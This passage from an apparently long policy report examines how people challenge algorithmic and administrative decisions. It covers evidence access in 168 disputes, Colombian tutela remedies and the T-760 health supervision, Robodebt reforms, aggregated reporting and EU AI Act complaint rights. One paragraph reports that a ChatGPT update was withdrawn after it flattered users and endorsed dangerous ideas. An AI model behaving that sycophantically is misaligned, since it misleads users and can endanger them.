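Modest differences at each stage compound into a large one. Suppose that people in one group are 30% less likely than others to get through each of the five stages. They are then only about 17% as likely as others to get through all five (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). If the software also wrongs this group twice as often as others, the group still produces only about a third as many cases as its size would suggest (2 × 0.17 = 0.34), so the statistical test for over-represented groups would not detect the disparity.

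### Access to evidence in 168 cases

Stewart examined the last stage, obtaining evidence. The study collected 168 disputes over algorithms from 19 countries between 2012 and 2025, in areas including employment, housing, policing and government benefits. It counted challengers as having full access to evidence if they had the input data, the outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases. It counted access as partial if they had the outputs or could infer a pattern from overall figures.

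| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved | Success among resolved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Challengers with some access won 101 of 109 resolved cases, or 93%, and those without any won 1 of 11. The one success without access was in California, where officials reversed mass lockouts from unemployment accounts after a public outcry. All six challenges that failed despite full access were suits against online platforms. Stewart attributes these failures to a US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, whatever evidence the challenger has.

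A good explanation did not make up for missing evidence. In four of the cases, the organisation gave a detailed account of the factors behind its decision but no way to check it, and all four challenges failed. Among challengers who had evidence, the quality of the explanation made almost no difference. This is a concern for Colombia's new transparency directive, which lets an agency supply an explanation instead of source code.

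Stewart writes that the association between access to evidence and winning "almost certainly reflects selection effects", so the figures do not show that evidence raises a person's chance of winning from 9% to 93%. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and people may drop a case once the evidence shows that nothing went wrong. Defendants who expect damaging disclosures often settle. Judges may also be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong, so the strength of the case may explain both the access and the win.

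The coding rules make this problem worse. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system, and no access if their claims were general. A case could therefore count as one with evidence partly because it was strong.

Stewart coded all the cases alone, then recoded 50 of them after two weeks and reached the same result on access in 47 and on the outcome in 48. That is good evidence that the coding is consistent, but a single coder can repeat the same mistake. For example, Stewart coded SyRI as having full access, although the Dutch state never disclosed the risk model. Counting SyRI as a case without access would change the success rate among cases without access from one in 11 to two in 12.

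The number of failures without access also varies within the study, from 10 in the main results to 12 in a second table and 13 in the full list of cases. Three of those 13 appear elsewhere in the text as examples of people who had evidence and lost anyway. The group is so small that even a few disputed codes matter.

The group with access would still have a higher success rate under quite harsh assumptions. If every unresolved case without access succeeded and every unresolved case with access failed, the success rates would be 64% without access and 72% with it. This is unlikely, but it would shrink the gap from 84 points to 8, so most of the gap depends on unresolved cases.

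The study also defines success in a way that suits large lawsuits better than small claims. A judgment for the challenger, a court order or a regulator's finding counts whatever it is worth, but a settlement counts only if it is at least $50,000. The threshold excludes payments that defendants make just to end a nuisance, but it also excludes settlements of honest claims over a few months of benefits. Grant Bauserman's original dispute with Michigan was over $19,910, so a settlement for the full amount would not have counted.

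The study also cannot show whether complaints work better than audits, because its list includes both. The successes include a Los Angeles police programme that ended after an audit found bias, and a California gang database from which officials removed more than 12,000 entries after a state audit.

Unlike the Colombian data, the study gives some information on representation. Government agencies had access to evidence in all 34 of their resolved cases, and public interest groups, unions and academics had it in 51 of 55. Private lawyers and people without a lawyer had it in only 23 of 32. The tutela lets people file without a lawyer, but those who do may have the most trouble getting the evidence needed to dispute a formula.

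Stewart proposes to give people that evidence before they sue. Anyone who received an adverse decision could ask within 30 days to test the system, then submit up to 50 altered versions of their own data and see whether the result changed, without seeing the code. The nephew in Bogotá could have entered his aunt's details as if she lived alone and learned whether his household's income had put her in D1. In Arkansas, removing a client's diabetes from the form would have changed nothing, a strong hint that the software ignored it. The proposal would help most with formulas, where the Sisbén tutelas uncovered nothing, but people would still have to know about the system and suspect the right factor.

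### What researchers learn from the cases that surface

Pi and colleagues chose cases differently in their study of how people contest AI. They searched a public database of AI incidents for words such as "protest" and "petition" as well as "lawsuit", so that court cases would not dominate, and got 296 results. They added cases from news reports and two earlier academic collections, and narrowed these down to 87 candidates and then to 43 cases. They stopped when further cases revealed nothing new about who complains, how institutions respond or what happens next. This is a sensible way to find the different kinds of dispute, but not to estimate how common they are.

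One researcher coded all 43 cases, and two others each independently coded half of them. The second reader disagreed with the first on 12 cases, mostly because the second had found court documents, regulators' decisions or news reports that the first had missed. Since this happened even with well-documented cases, Stewart's list of 168, which only one person coded, probably contains a fair number of errors.

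Pi and colleagues also describe how institutions respond to a challenge. Some deny responsibility or play down the harm, some defend the algorithm, and others avoid scrutiny, restrict people's ability to complain, or delay and make limited concessions. Several of these responses leave fewer cases to study. When an agency gives in before a person files, there is no court record, whereas Manuela and Francisco's claim about their score left one even though it became moot.

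Lawyers see some of the disputes that never reach court. For *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, Fraser and Stardust (2025) interviewed 20 people in Australia, including barristers, solicitors, policy advisers, academics and consumer advocates. They did so partly to learn why the country had seen so little litigation over automated decisions, and so little of it successful, even after Robodebt. They recruited people from their professional networks and asked them to suggest others. Each interview lasted about an hour, and participants could edit the transcript.

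Almost all of them thought public interest litigation had some role, and those who had worked as litigators were the most positive. Kate Bower, then at the consumer group CHOICE, called it "the last stop" when other kinds of advocacy have failed. David Lindsay, a law professor, objected that lawsuits come after the harm, when the aim should be to prevent it. Vicki Sentas, a legal scholar who takes part in such cases, warned that a lawsuit can entrench an injustice.

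Terry Carney, the tribunal member who had ruled against Robodebt in 2017, was concerned that Australian courts can review whether a government decision was lawful, but not whether it was right on the facts. A lawful formula that gives bad results could therefore pass a court's review. Carney wanted better use of the tribunals, which can reconsider the facts, although his own rulings there had not stopped Robodebt.

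Fraser and Stardust also list familiar obstacles to public interest litigation in Australia. A lawsuit is expensive, the loser may have to pay the other side's costs, and the people most willing to sue may not have legal standing. Someone with a wrongful debt of A$2,000 has good reason to pay it rather than sue. The participants were professionals chosen for their experience of law, advocacy or policy, so they were better able to explain why a case is hard to run than why most people with a wrong decision never call a lawyer.

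## Whether a ruling for one person repairs the system

People who never contact a lawyer can benefit from someone else's case, but only if the court's order also applies to people who didn't bring the case. Most orders don't, and the broader remedies available to courts tend to be slower or harder to enforce.

### From one record to a whole policy

The narrowest remedy is an order that covers only the complainant. Under article 23 of Colombia's tutela decree, the judge must restore the right and, where possible, the situation before the violation. In Inés's case, that meant correcting her birth date and working out what the agency owed her. Such an order is easy to enforce because anyone can check whether the agency obeyed, but it gives the agency no reason to look for other birth dates that don't match the civil registry.

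The constitutional court can also extend a ruling to people in the same position. Article 36 of the decree limits its tutela rulings to the case at hand, but the court has made exceptions since 2001. That year, in SU-1023, it protected all the pensioners of the Flota Mercante Grancolombiana, a shipping company in liquidation that had stopped paying them, including those who had not sued. It did so because paying only those who had sued would have used up money the company also owed to the others. Ordinary tutela judges do not have this power, so the judge in Bello could correct only one household's outdated Sisbén score.

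This remedy suits software better than paper files, because the agency can search its database for everyone else with the same fault.

A non-binding request to an agency covers more people than an order for one person, but it has less force. In Manuela and Francisco's case, the court urged two city offices to give full information to older people in a similar position. The offices can decide how to do this, which is sensible when the judges have heard only one case, but nobody can be held in contempt for ignoring the request.

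Damages put pressure on an agency through its budget. Article 25 of the decree lets a tutela judge award them only if the complainant has no other legal route and the violation was manifest and clearly arbitrary. Another court then usually sets the amount. The Michigan settlement that followed Bauserman's constitutional claim came to about $6,700 per person for roughly 3,000 people, before legal costs. Damages can compensate people after the agency has switched the system off, but paying them doesn't reveal what was wrong with it.

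The widest remedy is the structural one, an order that changes a system or policy for everyone affected. Article 27 of the decree keeps the judge in charge of the case until the authority has fully restored the right, so the court can supervise the changes for years. A structural order can also be modest. In T-323 of 2024, which concerned a judge who had consulted ChatGPT in a dispute over a child's health charges, the court told the judiciary's governing council to issue guidance on AI for the whole judiciary.

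### A pension paid before the ruling

A case can lose the chance of a wider remedy if the authority gives in before the court rules. This nearly happened in the case of Celmira Guerrero, an 88-year-old woman, described in the Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-111 de 2026* (2026). Officials read the papers and made the decisions in her case themselves, without an algorithm.

Guerrero's daughter received a disability pension and died in February 2021. In August 2022 Guerrero asked Colpensiones, the state pension agency, to transfer the pension to her. The agency investigated and confirmed that she had depended completely on her daughter. It still refused, because children come before parents and the daughter had left a son of 22 who might qualify. He would qualify if he had been studying and financially dependent on his mother, but the agency had already rejected the application he made in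 2021 because he had not proved that he was a student.

Guerrero told the agency that he had been working since 2018 and that it could confirm this in a national register. In August 2024 he swore before a notary that he had no claim. Colpensiones issued six decisions against her between October 2022 and December 2024, counting internal appeals.

She filed a tutela in May 2025. Two courts in Bucaramanga held it inadmissible that July, mainly because she could sue in the labour courts. The constitutional court selected her file on 31 October. On 22 December Colpensiones granted the pension, with arrears of about 70 million pesos (roughly 18,000 US dollars). It had looked the grandson up in two databases and found that he was working when his mother died.

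Guerrero now had what she had asked for, so the case was moot. A Colombian judge may end a case without ruling on the merits if the authority has satisfied the claim or another event has made an order pointless. Judges must rule on the merits only when the harm that the tutela was meant to prevent has already happened. If the court had stopped, the record would have shown that two courts rejected a complaint and an agency later paid voluntarily.

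The court went on to declare that Colpensiones had violated her right to due process. It also found that the agency had apparently paid under pressure from the court's selection of the case, since the decision to pay relied on information Guerrero had already provided. The court urged the agency to handle such claims more carefully, but did not order a search for other people whom Colpensiones had refused because a relative might have a better claim.

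Colpensiones also conceded at least some of the disputes behind the Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-053 de 2025* (2025), *Sentencia T-214 de 2025* (2025) and *Sentencia T-055 de 2026* (2026) before the court ruled. In *Sentencia T-119 de 2026* (2026), a man obtained his disability pension before the ruling, and the court warned Colpensiones, a private pension fund and the finance ministry. Colpensiones handles so many claims that a handful of moot cases may be no more than one would expect. The court reviews too few tutelas for its rulings to show whether this is so.

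Outsiders can lose a lot of information when an agency concedes complaints before judgment. In the detection model, conceding nine out of ten complaints harms detection as much as having judges who recognise only one fault in ten. The agency still receives every complaint, so it could find the fault itself if it wanted to. A judge could preserve some of the information by asking the agency, before closing the case, why it changed its mind.

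### Sixteen orders to a health system

Colombia's best-known structural ruling on health care, T-760 of 2008, began with 22 tutelas. The court used them to issue 16 general orders, mostly to the health ministry. The Corte Constitucional's *Auto 2049 de 2025* (2025), issued that December, reviews all 16. The orders included requirements to keep the public benefits plan up to date, give members of the subsidised insurance scheme the same benefits as everyone else, record every refusal of care, and count health tutelas each year.

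A special chamber of three justices has supervised the orders since 2009. It collects reports from the ministry and comments from patients' groups, insurers and hospitals. It then asks whether the authority has taken suitable measures, whether these have had results, and whether the progress is large enough to last. It rates each order, or part of one, on a five-level scale. Supervision ends at the top two levels, while a low rating can lead to sanctions. By December 2025 the chamber had issued 69 assessments, with the following results.

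| Compliance | Number of orders | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 2 | Removing two obstacles to reimbursing insurers; informing new members of their rights |
| High | 1 | Clearing old reimbursement claims |
| Medium | 4 | Updating the benefits plan (two orders); prescribing care outside the standard plan; teaching judges about the ruling |
| Part medium, part low | 1 | Flow of money and medicine prices |
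| Low | 6 | Timely access to care; register of refusals; rankings of insurers and hospitals; reimbursement procedure; universal coverage; counting tutelas |
| None | 2 | Equal benefits and adequate funding in both schemes |

After 17 years of supervision, three of the 16 orders are therefore complete or nearly complete. But the ratings understate some of the progress. The two schemes now offer the same benefits, but the court gives those orders its lowest rating because the funding is still inadequate.

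MIPRES, the online prescribing tool, also came out of this process. It shows what changes a court can seek through long supervision, although it is ordinary software and so does not test how well courts can repair a machine learning model. The chamber has told the ministry to add wheelchairs to the tool, record all its errors, and consider alerts for frequent errors and for refusals of services that already have a code. A tutela judge with ten days to decide about one patient's wheelchair would be unlikely to order changes this broad.

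The health ministry (Minsalud) seems to have responded faster to sanctions than to reports. In July 2025, a contempt case against the minister over the two funding orders led to the Corte Constitucional's *Auto 1002 de 2025* (2025). In December, the chamber opened new contempt proceedings over the same orders and demanded an immediate action plan. Five days later, Minsalud's *Resolución 002605 de 2025* (2025) set the basic premium for each member of the subsidised scheme at 95% of the premium in the contributory scheme, as the court had asked in 2016. The ministry also issued a resolution on the action plan.

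### Why the number of health tutelas keeps rising

T-760 was supposed to make health tutelas unnecessary over time. Instead, they rose from 3.04 per 1,000 insured people in 2022 to 4.75 in 2024, according to ministry figures in the Corte Constitucional's *Auto 1280 de 2025* (2025). The chamber concluded that the measures taken so far had been unsuitable because they had not reduced the number of tutelas.

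The rise shows that a very large number of people still think they need a judge to get care, but it doesn't show that T-760 made no difference, because nobody knows how many tutelas there would have been without it. The chamber thought part of the increase after 2021 might come from patients returning to treatment after the pandemic. Pacientes Alto Costo, a patients' organisation, blamed insurers' financial problems, the crisis in public hospitals and a shortage of specialists, among other things. Several of these problems fall under orders that the government has not carried out, so the figures may be better evidence of poor compliance than of how well structural remedies work.

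The count is weak evidence. The ministry used a different method each year from 2022 to 2024, but told the court that the method had stayed the same. It also left out complaints against the prison service, arguing that the prison service is not part of the health system. Using the court's Pretoria tool, the chamber found that at least 450 of 1,216 such complaints from 2022 were requests for health care.

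More seriously, the ministry did not identify the structural failures behind the complaints in any of the three years, although the court had been asking for this since 2016. In its 2024 report, the ministry mentioned the refusals and delays that patients complain about but did not explain why they happen. The chamber lowered its rating of the counting order from medium to low.

### Whether individual rulings favour those who sue

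Ana María Soleibe, president of the Colombian Medical Federation, argues in Sur's *Las tutelas, el termómetro de un sistema de salud que no aprende* that access to health care now depends on the ability to litigate. This objection is serious when the benefit is scarce. If a judge orders an operation for next week, the hospital may have to postpone someone who is sicker but did not sue. Housing programmes with fixed budgets raise the same problem.

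The objection is weaker against orders to correct records. Nobody else loses anything when an agency corrects Inés's birth date, and Guerrero's pension did not reduce another widow's or mother's entitlement. Refusing such orders would make the outcome more equal only by leaving more people with wrong records.

Individual cases can also help people who never went to court, as the 22 tutelas behind T-760 did when the two schemes' benefits became the same. But this answers the objection only if someone applies the finding to everyone else. Soleibe writes that the authorities have neglected the T-760 orders, and the court's own ratings largely support her.

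She does not want fewer complaints, and she praises the national health regulator's earlier system, which sorted them by the danger to the patient. Since the regulator dropped it, she writes, a complaint about a refused cancer treatment has gone through the same procedure as a minor administrative request. The regulator reports that 90% of cases are closed, but she says insurers close most of them themselves and nobody verifies the result. This is an opinion column with a clear position on health reform, but the problem she describes would make any set of complaints less useful for finding faults.

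### Making tribunal rulings visible

Australia had the opposite problem during Robodebt. The tribunal ruled correctly hundreds of times, but its rulings stayed private. Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations were meant to prevent a repeat. The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) lists what the government had done by November 2024. Services Australia, named in the first recommendation, succeeded the Department of Human Services.

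| Recommendation | Status |
|---|---|
| Services Australia should bring legally significant tribunal cases to senior officials | Ongoing |
| Its lawyers should be trained to give proper weight to tribunal rulings | Ongoing |
| Social Services should identify significant rulings and show them to its secretary | Implemented |
| The new tribunal should publish significant first-instance rulings on social security | Implemented |
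| An expert council should return to monitor administrative review | Ongoing |
| Officials should have a legal duty to help the ombudsman | Ongoing |
| Automated decisions should have a consistent legal framework, with algorithms open to expert scrutiny | Ongoing |
| A body should monitor and audit automated decisions | Ongoing |

These are the government's own ratings, and "implemented" means that a procedure exists, not that it has caught a fault. Publication is probably the most valuable change. The law that created the new tribunal requires it to publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law or have significant implications for policy. Under that rule, the tribunal would almost certainly have had to publish Carney's ruling of March 2017. The department could not have kept the ruling private by declining to appeal, and other people with Robodebt demands could have cited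 it.

A rule about significant rulings may miss a fault that shows up only in ordinary ones. In Michigan, a judge who found no evidence of fraud in one case had not decided any important legal question, but the agency lost almost every time. Detecting that pattern requires counting losses by cause. The monthly report of active cases that Services Australia now sends Social Services would be a natural place for this count.

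The measures aimed directly at software had moved more slowly. The government accepted the recommendation for a monitoring body but promised only to consider creating one or giving the job to an existing body. It was still preparing legislation on the duty to help the ombudsman, whom two departments had misled about Robodebt.

### Reports that add up to an evaluation

A complaint system can be designed from the start to look for patterns. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose this for AI systems already in use. People affected by a particular system report specific experiences with it, and an administrator combines the reports over time to learn how the system behaves. Certain patterns in the reports lead the administrator to act, for example by investigating further or returning to an older version of the software.

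Two American databases show why the second and third parts matter. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank or lender to the company, which has to respond. The vaccine reporting system is instead designed to detect side effects that turn up unusually often. Outside researchers have found worrying patterns in the bureau's complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that came from analysing them together. That assessment may be too harsh, because the bureau has long said that complaints help it decide what to investigate. The two systems still differ in design, and a tutela is much closer to the bureau's model.

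Informal complaints sometimes lead to a system-wide fix too. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT about a week after users began posting examples of it flattering them and endorsing dangerous ideas. The examples spread quickly because they were funny or alarming. A welfare score that is one step too high is neither, so complaints about it won't spread the same way.

It also matters who runs the reporting system. An agency that collects reports about its own software can investigate and correct faults quickly, but it can also define the scope too narrowly or ignore the results. A hospital or an agency that buys software from a contractor can pressure the supplier. An outside group is more independent but knows little beyond the reports, and several such projects have shut down when their funding ran out. A constitutional court would be unusual in being both independent and able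 to give orders.

Colombia already has much of what the proposal requires. Every tutela reaches one court, and Pretoria groups similar cases among the more than 2,500 rulings that arrive each day. The country lacks a label for cases involving software and a rule about what happens next. For example, a rule could require the planning department to check a random sample of surveys after fifty tutelas about the same Sisbén question within three months. The auditor would use the complaints to decide where to look and the sample to estimate how many people the fault affected.

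Reports can still be too few, too unreliable or deliberately misleading, and some groups report much less than others. Dai and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say that only a working system can show how serious they are. To their knowledge, no public reporting system of this kind is in mainstream use for AI.

### Complaint rights in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act creates two rights that could supply such reports. Under article 85, anyone with grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act, whether or not they were a victim, can complain to a market surveillance authority, the type of national regulator that enforces it. The authority must take complaints into account when it decides what to examine, so a complaint can prompt an audit. Unlike the tutela, however, article 85 sets no deadline and gives the complainant no remedy.

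Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation when a public body or company bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. These systems include many that assess eligibility for public benefits. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. However, the study of 168 disputes found that an explanation without evidence rarely helps anyone win.

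Under the Act's general timetable, both rights apply from 2 August 2026. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the main rules for the systems it covers to 2 December 2027. People may therefore find the article 86 right hard to use before then.

Neither right would have covered most of the failed systems in this history. The Act is not meant to apply to software that only carries out rules written by people, which probably excludes MiDAS, Robodebt's averaging and the Arkansas care formula. The self-learning risk model in the Dutch childcare scandal would fit better, but the tax administration could have argued that the model only chose which files to examine, and that the decision to reclaim the money was based on missing receipts.
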